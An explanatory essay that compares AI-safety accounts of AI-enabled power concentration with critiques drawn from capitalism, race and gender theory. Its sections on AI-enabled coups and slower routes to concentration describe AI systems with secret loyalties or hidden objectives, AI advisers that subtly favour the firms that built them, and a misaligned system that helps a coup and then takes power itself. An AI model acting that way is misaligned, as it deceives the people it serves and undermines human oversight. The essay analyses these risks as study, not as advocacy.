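# AI-enabled power concentration and its relation to capitalism, race and gender

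## What do power, racial capitalism and patriarchy mean in this debate?

AI-enabled power concentration means that a small group uses AI to gain large, unchecked power over everyone else. The group might be the leaders of a company, a government, or a faction inside either. Some researchers treat this as one of the central risks of advanced AI because they think AI could do so much work, including that of soldiers and officials, that a few people could rule without the cooperation of the rest. Critics from political economy, Black studies, decolonial thought and feminism reply that AI already adds to the power of those who had the most, along lines of class, race and gender. The researchers mostly hold a discontinuity view, that AI could produce an unprecedented kind of concentrated power, while the critics hold a continuity view, that AI mainly extends existing structures.

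Many of the researchers belong to the AI safety community, which focuses on catastrophic risks from capable systems, such as a system escaping human control. The AI ethics community studies how systems already in use harm people and groups, such as hiring software that rejects qualified women. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024), a work of AI ethics, sets out feminist principles for AI research, the first of which is to examine power. The boundary between the two communities is loose, and people in both worry about concentrated power. They disagree about the distraction claim, which holds that warnings of future AI catastrophe draw attention or resources away from present harms.

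Most of the critics' terms are older than AI, and some have a technical meaning that differs from the everyday one. "Power" needs the most careful definition.

### Three faces of power

In *Power* (2005, first published in 1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes says that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. Social scientists disagree about where to look for this. Lukes set out three views, which later writers often call the three faces of power: deciding, setting the agenda, and shaping what people want. An invented case can illustrate all three, in which an AI company wants to build a data centre beside a town.

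Power can mean getting your way in a decision, as when residents object, the company lobbies, and the council votes for the company. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied this kind of power in New Haven in the 1950s. For each decision, he recorded whose proposals won and whose lost, and he counted the people with the highest proportion of successes as the most influential. Others can check this method, but it only works where there is open conflict.

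Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that power also includes setting the agenda, since powerful people often settle matters before any vote. Suppose the councillors know that the company could build elsewhere, so nobody proposes a tax on its electricity use. Residents grumble, but the tax never comes up at a meeting. Dahl would count no defeat for them, because the council made no decision. Klein and D'Ignazio describe something similar in research, where companies that control the data and the money determine which questions researchers can ask and which groups anyone bothers to collect data about.

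Lukes thought this was still too narrow, since Bachrach and Baratz assumed that people on the losing side at least know they have a grievance. He argued that power is most effective when it prevents the grievance from forming. Suppose the townspeople get much of their news and advice from the company's chatbot, which presents the spread of data centres as natural and inevitable. Nobody complains, even in private. In *AIgemony*, Bahrami (2025) suggests that AI lends itself to this kind of power because people often do not notice their subordination, even while they supply the system with data. He presents this as an initial proposal for others to investigate.

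Wants that a company has shaped can be hard to tell from plain contentment. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, objected that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with the analyst. Lukes replied that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. In the town, a researcher might compare the chatbot's users with residents who never used it, or tell the users what the data centre will do to their bills and see whether they mind. If they still do not mind, the claim that the company has shaped their wants looks much weaker. Anyone who says that AI products shape people's opinions needs to provide the same kind of evidence.

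Dahl measured the exercise of power. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, whom Dahl was attacking, cared more about who holds positions that allow them to make decisions with major consequences, whether or not they make them. The fear of AI-enabled power concentration is largely about capacity in Mills's sense, because a group that could override everyone else would be dangerous even before it did so. "Power" here always means power *over* people. Hannah Arendt used the word for people's ability to act together, but Lukes rejected that usage because it hides conflict.

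### Capital and labour

Capital accumulation is the reinvestment of profit to make more profit. Competition forces firms to do this. If the owners of an AI company spend their profits on luxuries while a rival spends its profits on chips and a better model, customers will drift to the rival. The owners therefore have to reinvest, however modest or greedy they are.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If a country's income is 100 and workers receive 60, the labour share is 60 per cent. If automation then raises income to 150 and total pay to 75, workers have more money than before, but their share falls to 50 per cent.

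Labour leverage is the power people have because rulers and owners need their work, taxes or military service. Dockers who can shut a port have this leverage even if their wages are poor. If AI did their work, a generous state allowance could replace their income but not their leverage. To explain why this matters, Lukes quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argues that wage-earners consent to capitalism as long as they can expect to improve their material conditions within it, and that this compromise has limits beyond which there may be crises.

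"Exploitation" ordinarily means unfair treatment. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, interviewed in *Transnationals, imperialist expropriation and fighting 'cannibal capitalism'* (Fuentes 2024), gives the classical Marxist sense, in which an employer profits from paid labour because the workers produce more than they receive. Expropriation means taking labour, land or data with little or no payment. In these senses, an AI company exploits its salaried engineers, however well it pays them, and expropriates an illustrator when it copies her pictures into its training data without paying. (Whether copyright law permits the copying is a separate question.) A worker in Nairobi who has a contract to label violent images for a very low wage is a borderline case, because it is a judgement call whether the payment is "little" enough for expropriation.

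Fraser regards expropriation as a permanent part of capitalism, according to a review of her book *Cannibal Capitalism* in the journal Historical Materialism. Marxists have often placed it at the start of capitalism instead, and called it "primitive accumulation". Fraser also ties expropriation to political status. People without enforceable rights have their labour or land taken, while those who have such rights get contracts, and the line between the two groups has tended to follow race.

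### Racial capitalism and coloniality

Racial capitalism is the theory that capitalism developed through racial hierarchy and still depends on it. Its best-known source is the political theorist Cedric Robinson's *Black Marxism* (1983). Robinson starts with racialism, his term for justifying a social order as natural by pointing to the supposed racial make-up of the people in it. He argues that Europeans practised racialism on one another, for example on Slavs and the Irish, before they practised it on Africans. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to erase such distinctions and leave only classes. Robinson thinks the opposite happened, and that the tendency was "not to homogenize but to differentiate" (quoted in Viewpoint Magazine's *The Shadow of the Plantation*, 2017). An excerpt from the first chapter of *Black Marxism*, published as *Racial Capitalism* (2022), describes capitalism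 less as a revolution against feudal society than as an extension of its social relations.

Robinson's main historical example is slavery. Slave labour continued alongside wage labour for more than 300 years after modern capitalism began, and he concludes that it is a mistake to treat it as part of a "pre-capitalist" stage. *Black Marxism*, a London Review of Books essay on his book, points out that he did not coin the phrase "racial capitalism". Marxists in South Africa had developed the idea earlier.

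The definition combines a historical claim, that capitalism developed through slavery and empire, with a claim that it needs racial hierarchy now. Evidence for the first does not settle the second. Klein and D'Ignazio also assert that markets rely on the production of social hierarchies. In one of their cases, American landlords buy software that rates prospective tenants using eviction, arrest and credit records. Those records come from a heavily racialised housing sector, so the ratings harm people of colour most, even when the landlord cares only about the rent.

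Coloniality refers to patterns of rule, labour and knowledge that outlast formal colonial government. The term comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. Muldoon and Wu (2023) apply it to AI in *Artificial intelligence in the colonial matrix of power*. They describe an international division of digital labour in which workers in poorer countries produce value for Western technology companies. They also argue that developers present AI systems as universal and objective even though Western values and ideas dominate them.

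### Patriarchy, social reproduction and intersectionality

Patriarchy is a social order in which men as a group hold more power than women, although some women may be powerful and some men powerless. Klein and D'Ignazio see an example of this in AI research, where men predominate and therefore have more say over what researchers study and build.

Social reproduction is the care, housework and child-rearing, mostly done by women, that keep a workforce alive. In *Beyond Economism with Nancy Fraser*, an episode of the podcast The Dig, the interviewer summarises Fraser's view that paid production depends on homes where people eat, sleep and bring up children. For example, an engineer can spend twelve hours a day on a new AI model because somebody else collects the children and cooks, which is work the company needs but does not pay for.

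Who does the work traditionally assigned to women depends on race and class as well as gender. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) observes that many white women entered professions once closed to them by handing their "female" duties to poor and minority women. Her article introduced the term "intersectionality" for the claim that race, gender and class combine to produce harms that none of them explains alone. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists in Boston, had already described "interlocking" systems of oppression, after its members were overlooked in white women's groups and in male-led Black and socialist groups.

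Crenshaw's central example is a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession, the company laid people off by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had been hiring women for years, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. It said they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both".

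In another of her cases, against Hughes Helicopters, the court let a Black woman use only statistics about Black women. Too few of them held the relevant jobs for her to have shown a significant disparity. An auditor of an AI system can face the same problem. Results that look tolerable for women overall and for Black people overall may hide poor results for Black women, and the sample of Black women may be too small to prove it.

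In Crenshaw's account, only some harms to Black women are intersectional. She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one direction or several can cause an accident. A Black woman may face the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, or both at once. Sometimes she faces discrimination specific to Black women, which is not the sum of race and sex discrimination.

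The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (2000), in *The Politics of Black Feminist Thought*, the opening chapter of *Black Feminist Thought*, uses "intersectionality" for particular combinations, such as race with gender, and "matrix of domination" for the way a whole society organises them. *The Difference That Power Makes* (Collins, 2017) illustrates this with the United States and Brazil, which both took a large part in the African slave trade but where race, class and gender combine quite differently. Collins concedes that intersectionality has no standard definition, and theorists still dispute whether capitalism, racism and patriarchy form one system or several.

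### Structures and persons

All of these concepts except power are used mainly in structural explanations. A structural explanation is based on rules, incentives and positions that would lead most people in the same place to act in much the same way, while an agent-based explanation is based on what particular people wanted and chose. Suppose an AI company releases a model before its staff have finished the safety tests. An agent-based explanation is that the chief executive was reckless. A structural one is that a rival was about to launch and investors were restless, so almost anyone in the job would have done the same. A rough test is whether the outcome would have been different under another chief executive.

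The General Motors layoffs show that a structure can cause harm even when nobody acts with malice at the time. A manager in the 1970s had only to apply the seniority rule for Black women to lose their jobs, because the company had earlier refused to hire them and they had little seniority. But somebody had made that earlier decision, so the agent-based account also explains part of what happened. Robinson's theory applies similar reasoning on a larger scale. Kelley (2019), in *What Did Cedric Robinson Mean by Racial Capitalism*, stresses that Robinson was not alleging a conspiracy.

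Lukes leans towards structure. He faults Bachrach and Baratz for treating every exclusion from politics as somebody's decision, when group habits and ordinary institutional practices can keep an issue out without anyone choosing to. Critics of AI companies mostly reason this way, while researchers who warn of AI-enabled power concentration more often describe a person, such as a president, general or chief executive, who uses AI to take control. The accounts can be combined, since a structure may create an enormously powerful position whose holder's character then determines what happens. But someone who fears a would-be dictator asks who holds the position and what restrains them, while someone who fears the structure expects much the same trouble from the next holder.

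## Why do some researchers treat AI-enabled power concentration as a central risk?

Much of the researchers' case is that most people have kept leverage through their labour, even under dictators, and would lose it if AI did the work and the fighting. *Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours, makes this argument at length. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to tackle global problems, ranks the issue among the most pressing in the world, but below a takeover by AI systems themselves.

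"Power is already concentrated today," Hadshar writes, and she calls this "a problem in its own right". More than 800 million people live on under $3 a day, while the world's three richest men have a combined fortune of over $1 trillion. Almost six billion people live under governments that do not hold free and fair elections. But she thinks power is still dispersed enough that it could become much more concentrated. Global income inequality is falling, over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no country earns much more than a quarter of world GDP. No company earns as much as 1 per cent. Walmart has the largest revenue, at $680 billion, or about 0.6 per cent of world GDP, and this overstates its share because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from other firms.

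### Definitions of extreme concentration

Hadshar worries that a small number of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

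Both definitions leave out a lot that people would ordinarily call concentrated power. Suppose a president uses AI surveillance and automated police to abolish elections in a medium-sized country, and a neighbouring army removes him five years later. He was a dictator, but neither definition applies, because he decided nothing for the rest of the world and his rule did not last. The definitions can also disagree. Suppose a few AI companies permanently dominate the world economy and most people lose all influence over it, while governments still settle some important questions, such as whether to go to war. Stead and Hobbs could call this extreme concentration, but Hadshar could not, because the companies do not make all the important decisions.

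The definitions also treat unused power differently. Stead and Hobbs require the group to exercise its power over others, so a company that could override every government but never did would not qualify. Hadshar sometimes writes of people who make all the important decisions and sometimes of people who have the power to make them. The second wording would include that company. The fear of concentrated power is largely about capacity, in Mills's sense, so this broader wording suits it.

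### From automation to political power

Hadshar first argues that AI could concentrate power by making human labour less valuable. The printing press helped move power from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines helped move it from landowners to capitalists. But each of these inventions automated only a few kinds of work, so displaced people could learn to do something else, whereas AI could automate many kinds at once. If it became better and cheaper than people at most tasks, including new ones, displaced workers would have few other jobs to move into. Money that now pays wages would go to the owners of AI systems and other capital. About half of world GDP, or roughly $50 trillion a year, currently goes to human labour.

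She concedes that some wages could rise for a while. If AI could do every part of building a house except the plumbing, plumbers might become very well paid. But builders would then have a strong incentive to automate plumbing, and the owners of the AI would get richer in the meantime.

Nobody knows when this might happen. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the surveyors asked about full automation of labour instead, the date was 2116. Some delay between ability and adoption makes sense, but a gap of almost seventy years suggests the answers depended heavily on the wording. The answers are also old, as the survey dates from 2023. By 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei noted in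 *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

These researchers also argue that AI could let a small group do work that now takes many people. At its peak the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone running something that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable, but a leader with a large AI workforce would not have to. Those with the best AI systems would gain the most. Access to these systems may narrow, since companies already use some models without releasing them and will have more reason to withhold models that become more dangerous. AI could also replace staff inside the AI companies, including people who might have objected to what their employer was doing.

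Automated AI research could also give one developer a lasting lead. Suppose one company is six months behind another. If both progress at the same steady pace, the gap stays at six months. But if the leader's AI starts to do the research, and each improvement speeds up the next, the leader might make several years' worth of progress in those six months. Researchers call this acceleration an intelligence explosion. It may never happen, or it may end early and let the follower catch up. This is the most speculative part of the argument, but the rest doesn't depend on it. Even if several companies stayed level, their owners could still gain at the expense of everyone who works for a living.

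Hadshar describes three routes from advanced AI to political power: power grabs, economic forces and interference with public understanding. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize control of an existing institution, for example through a military coup.

Economic forces could instead make a company or country so rich that it can buy influence over existing institutions or ignore them. In the extreme case, it outgrows the rest of the world. As a hypothetical example, if a country began with half of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would have 99 per cent of output after about twenty years. Hadshar thinks outgrowing the world would be hard because the country would need to start with more than half of world GDP, give up some gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading.

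Most people would have reason to oppose all this, so anyone who seeks power has reason to stop them from understanding it. Hadshar mentions secrecy, personalised persuasion campaigns, and AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intended the bias. In her fictional example, a company called Apex has systems that supply the analysis for a council directing all American AI development. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's AI models forecast economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger and are told that it serves the national interest. In Lukes's terms, Apex has controlled the agenda and shaped what people want, without a coup.

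Hadshar admits that interference with public understanding is the least studied of the routes, and she doubts that it could produce extreme concentration by itself. She worries most about combinations of routes. For example, a company might use its wealth to buy political influence and its chatbots to calm the public.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will carry out orders, and workers whose output pays for both. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this need naturally spreads power through society. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.) Even when nobody refuses to cooperate, a government that lives on taxes has a selfish reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content, because they then work better, pay more and rebel less.

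A strike works when it harms the employer or the state more than a concession would. When dockers shut a port, food may run short within days, but if machines unload the ships, a dockers' strike no longer interrupts the supply. Similarly, an unarmed crowd cannot defeat an army, but it can win if enough soldiers refuse to shoot at it, and automated weapons might fire whenever ordered. Hadshar concludes that under full automation "strikes and uprisings won't have any bite".

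Most people could lose this leverage well before full automation. If machines did nearly all the work but a few thousand technicians still had to maintain them, a strike by the technicians could be devastating, but no one else would have that leverage.

The need for human cooperation has been an unreliable safeguard. The Khmer Rouge, one of Hadshar's examples of unchecked power, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and its human soldiers obeyed. It lost power when Vietnam invaded. Hadshar thinks AI could also remove the check of foreign invasion, if one power came to dominate the world and no outside enemy remained. People would not be able to wait for a dictator to die either, since AI systems could go on enforcing his wishes after his death.

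### AI-enabled coups

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Forethought's researchers think this could change once AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning. They identify three risk factors: AI that is loyal only to a leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

Developers could train military robots to obey one person, whereas a general has to earn soldiers' loyalty and can lose it. This could begin without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival is rising. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

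An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the public but actually serve a particular person. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, although Hadshar describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Exclusive access means that only a few executives or officials can use AI that far surpasses everyone else's at planning, persuasion or weapons development.

Small forces have taken over states before. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Hadshar cites the view that coups are coordination games, in which the plotters win if they can keep everyone else from resisting together. If so, AI would matter mainly because it would replace the soldiers and officials who might have resisted, rather than because it would reduce the number of plotters, which can already be tiny.

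Solving alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals that people intend, would not remove the danger, because an aligned system might pursue a would-be dictator's goals. A misaligned system might also help with a coup and later take power itself. Forethought considers the risk serious even when several AI companies compete, but greater when a single project leads.

But all of its scenarios assume AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and most assume that armies or governments have come to rely on it. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, whom Hadshar cites, gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. A coup in one country would also not meet Hadshar's definition of extreme concentration, although it could lead to it if that country was ahead of the rest of the world in AI.

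### Slower routes

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without a coup or any other plot to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. For example, a café sells coffee that people like because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work.

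Competition could force owners to replace staff they would rather keep, because a firm that insists on human managers may lose to one whose AI decides faster. People also adjust in advance. A student who expects AI to do all translation will not train as a translator, and the resulting shortage gives companies another reason to use AI. As firms grow richer, they can press governments and the public to accept the change.

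Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay comfortable but have less and less say over the economy. In the absolute form, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

Hadshar treats this process as overlapping with power concentration but not identical to it, because it could end with AI systems in control and no human group at the top. The same pressures could also disempower most people and leave a few in charge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed a lot of human help, people would keep much of their leverage.

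Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*, which Hadshar cites for more detail, is about how AI could change a government's incentives. The title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live on oil to neglect people whose taxes they do not need. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might similarly cater to those companies. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army. The citizens of an automated state might also keep their votes, but Hadshar responds that elections may come too rarely to have much influence if AI changes the world very fast, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them.

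In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei also argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that without this need a few very rich people could in effect control government policy. He puts John D. Rockefeller's fortune at about 2 per cent of American GDP, which would be $600 billion today, and Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion. Fortunes of this size alone are little evidence of a threat to democracy, since American democracy survived Rockefeller's and the Supreme Court broke up his oil company in 1911. But Rockefeller needed workers, who could strike, whereas Amodei expects AI eventually to be able to do everything.

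Amodei also fears deliberate seizures of power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. His job gives him an interest in ranking China first, because he also wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and a ban would hold back his company's Chinese competitors. Forethought puts the leaders of AI projects alongside heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup. Amodei does include his own industry, and in a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power that had gathered there "almost overnight, almost by accident".

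### Reasons why power might stay distributed

Hadshar gives several reasons why extreme concentration may never happen. AI might never get very good at crucial tasks such as persuasion. The feedback loop from automating AI research might be weak, so that no developer keeps a big lead. If commercial competition stays strong, ordinary customers will keep getting better models, which could even out differences in what people can do. Governments might redistribute the gains from automation. People who doubt that AI reliably does what its users want may hesitate to use it in a coup, in case it turns on them.

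She also expects resistance, because nearly everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration, including most of today's politicians and billionaires. They will try very hard to keep their power if they can tell what is going on, but secrecy and speed could prevent them from noticing until it is too late. Even if they kept their power, that would not in itself help the people who have little power now.

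Concentration might reduce some dangers. A sole developer would not need to skimp on safety to beat rivals, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. A ruler whose position was completely secure might have less reason to repress people, and might choose to make them rich. Hadshar does not find this hopeful case compelling, because people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and nothing would oblige even a good ruler to stay good. She calls the probability of extreme concentration "high enough to be very concerning", without giving a number.

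She also gives the issue priority because so few people work on it. Many people oppose monopoly and dictatorship, but she knew of only a few dozen who were trying to prevent extreme concentration of power through AI. As of September 2025, she knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Someone could therefore think present-day poverty or repression is a greater evil and still agree with her that one more researcher would do more good working on AI-enabled power concentration.

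### A survey of experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical estimates from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

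Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave power centralisation a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, close to the highest score of 3.49. They put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm at 18 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 25), or 11 per cent with practical safeguards. When asked to choose three top concerns, 23.5 per cent of all respondents included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8 per cent. An even spread of choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

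The 18 per cent is not an estimate of extreme concentration in Hadshar's sense, because the category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", also covered increased inequality. An expert who expected AI profits to widen the gap between rich and poor could give it a high probability without expecting anyone to seize a government. "Catastrophic" was also broad, and could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. One expert justified the probability of "severe" harm, the level below, by citing the money investors would lose if big firms squeezed out AI start-ups.

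The panel has weaknesses too. Only 80 of its members claimed expertise in this risk, and Saeri and colleagues took severity ratings only from people with relevant knowledge. They warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters have. Of the 211 panellists whose region they list, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa, so the panel included very few people from the parts of the world with the least control over AI.

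## How do critics trace concentrated AI power to capitalist accumulation?

The researchers ask what would happen if AI made most people's work unnecessary. Critics from political economy begin further back, with the question of why a handful of companies are in a position to build such AI at all. Their answer is that capitalism rewards firms for growing and punishes those that stand still, and that AI makes size more of an advantage than usual. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

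1. Competition forces technology firms to reinvest their profits in AI.
2. The most advanced AI has high fixed costs and improves with scale, which favours the firms that can spend most.
3. Ownership of AI, and of the computers it runs on, therefore concentrates.
4. Employers use AI to automate work, which moves income from wages to capital.
5. The owners' wealth buys political influence, which they use to protect the arrangement.

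The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, comes closest to a full argument linking concentrated AI power to capitalist accumulation. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that AI is fundamentally about "concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", meaning firms such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Other critics make parts of this argument.

A falling labour share is not in itself evidence that power is concentrating. If a thousand firms each owned a few robots, wages might collapse without any small group gaining much power. Concentrated ownership of AI is also not in itself evidence that workers are losing out, since three companies could own all the world's AI while most people kept their jobs and their leverage.

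### Competition and reinvestment

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, describe the big developers as caught in an arms race for profits, data and market dominance. The industry's spending fits that description. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*, reports that Big Tech companies spent more than $180 billion on data centres in 2024 and that four of them expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025. OpenAI lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion.

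But "forces" is a little strong, because a company with a secure income can evidently choose how hard to race, at least for a few years. Apple has concentrated on small models that run on its own phones and computers, and its hold on the device market lets it do so. Microsoft pulled out of some data centre leases in 2025. A start-up that depends on investors' money has much less choice.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute also called AI a bubble and said that no profitable uses existed or were "even on the horizon". That was an overstatement even then, because *Artificial Power* itself describes Meta using AI to find the best-performing advertisements and cloud companies earning money on every chatbot query. The claim is even harder to believe now that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. It is also hard to reconcile with the accumulation argument, because owning AI would not make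 anyone rich if it had no profitable uses.

The AI Now Institute answers that the largest companies would pass their losses on. Utilities are building power plants and lines for data centres whose contracts last two years on average. If a company leaves, the utility's other customers pay for the plants and lines built for it. The institute blames data centres for a 37 per cent rise in Georgia's electricity bills in less than two years. On this account, the big firms win whether or not AI makes money, but if it doesn't, the public would pay for their mistakes.

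O'Neill and colleagues conclude from this race that AI has an economic alignment problem as well as a technical one. They argue that an economy built around endless growth is misaligned with human wellbeing and the environment, so the AI it produces probably will be too.

O'Neill and colleagues conflate a claim about companies with a claim about machines. The first, that a company racing its rivals will cut short its safety tests, is plausible, and it is the only one the accumulation argument needs. The second is that developers in a growth-oriented economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal, and O'Neill and colleagues do not explain how. Developers train chatbots to predict text, complete tasks and give answers that people rate highly. A model could learn all this at a strongly profit-driven company without acquiring economic growth as a goal.

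### Fixed costs and returns to scale

A company pays a fixed cost once, however many customers it has. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with a million customers must recover $1,000 from each, while a company with 100 million must recover $10. The larger company can charge less, or spend more on its next model. If models also get better as they get bigger, the larger company will have the better product.

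Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that the celebrated AI advances of the 2010s came mainly from the data and computing power that a few companies had amassed, rather than from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. The AI Now Institute dates this reliance on data and computing power to around 2012, when it became clear that older algorithms improved substantially with more of both. Technology giants then quickly hired the people who knew how to do this.

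Whittaker is as concerned about knowledge as about markets. Academics who want to study modern AI depend on the companies' resources, so the companies can influence what anyone finds out about AI and the business behind it. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. Such influence over research is close to the kind of power Lukes thought most effective, since people are unlikely to form a grievance over harms that nobody has been able to study.

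Some later cases fit her account of the technology poorly. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest using a fraction of the computing power, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17 per cent in a day. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the smallest model able to solve a given hard technical problem halves in size every three months. At that rate it would be a sixteenth of the size after a year, although building the first model to solve the problem remains expensive.

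The AI Now Institute replies that cutting-edge work still needs enormous computing power, and that DeepSeek is widely believed to have trained its model on the output of an OpenAI model. If so, companies that build models cheaply still depend on the expensive models of leading companies.

Whether being first is worth the money depends on what the AI is used for. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a group of scholars who doubt that more data leads to winner-takes-all markets, because a model that is 95 per cent accurate is seldom worth much more than one that is 94 per cent accurate. This seems right for a shop's customer service but wrong for breaking into a rival government's computers, where a small lead could be decisive. Returns to scale may therefore matter less for ordinary commerce than for the kind of power that worries Hadshar and Forethought.

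### Concentration along the supply chain

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated each part of the AI industry is. The index adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its score exceeds 1,800.

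| Part of the supply chain | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of advanced AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processor | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
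| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

These July 2026 figures do not fit the critics' account very well. Critics write most about the companies that make models and rent out computers, but those are the least concentrated parts of the industry. A market split equally among about nine firms would have an index of 1,150.

Open-weight models are a large part of the reason. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run or modify the models. The developer then cannot easily cut off users or raise the price. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, and American developers' models accounted for 33 per cent.

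The index probably makes the market look more open than it is. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare and switch between models, and its figures exclude people who use the ChatGPT app. Akimitsu warns that the data are a snapshot of a single platform. The index also treats each developer as independent, although in 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. Because the index measures how much people use models, it would not count a company's most powerful system if the company kept it to itself.

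Some critics had doubts about openness well before these models existed. *Inhuman Power* (2019), a Marxist study of AI by Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, argues that large companies stopped treating open-source software as a threat once they saw how it could serve them. According to Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020), the book argues that companies now see it as a source of free programming, recruits and platform customers.

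The AI Now Institute adds that somebody still has to run the models. If computing power stays scarce, the cloud companies profit from controlling it. If models become more efficient, the companies' costs fall, and people will use so much more AI that demand for data centres keeps growing, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. This argument is hard to refute because every outcome benefits Big Tech, which is a weakness. But it does imply that the three largest cloud companies should keep or increase their 63 per cent of the market as cheap open models spread, and it would be wrong if customers moved to their own machines or to smaller providers.

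The most concentrated parts of the industry lie mostly outside Big Tech's control. Google and Microsoft cannot make the best AI chips without machines from a Dutch company and packaging from a Taiwanese one. These suppliers have power that their profits do not reflect. If gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by only 0.1 per cent, so the seller cannot get very rich from it. But without gallium, a chipmaker cannot make the chip at all. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

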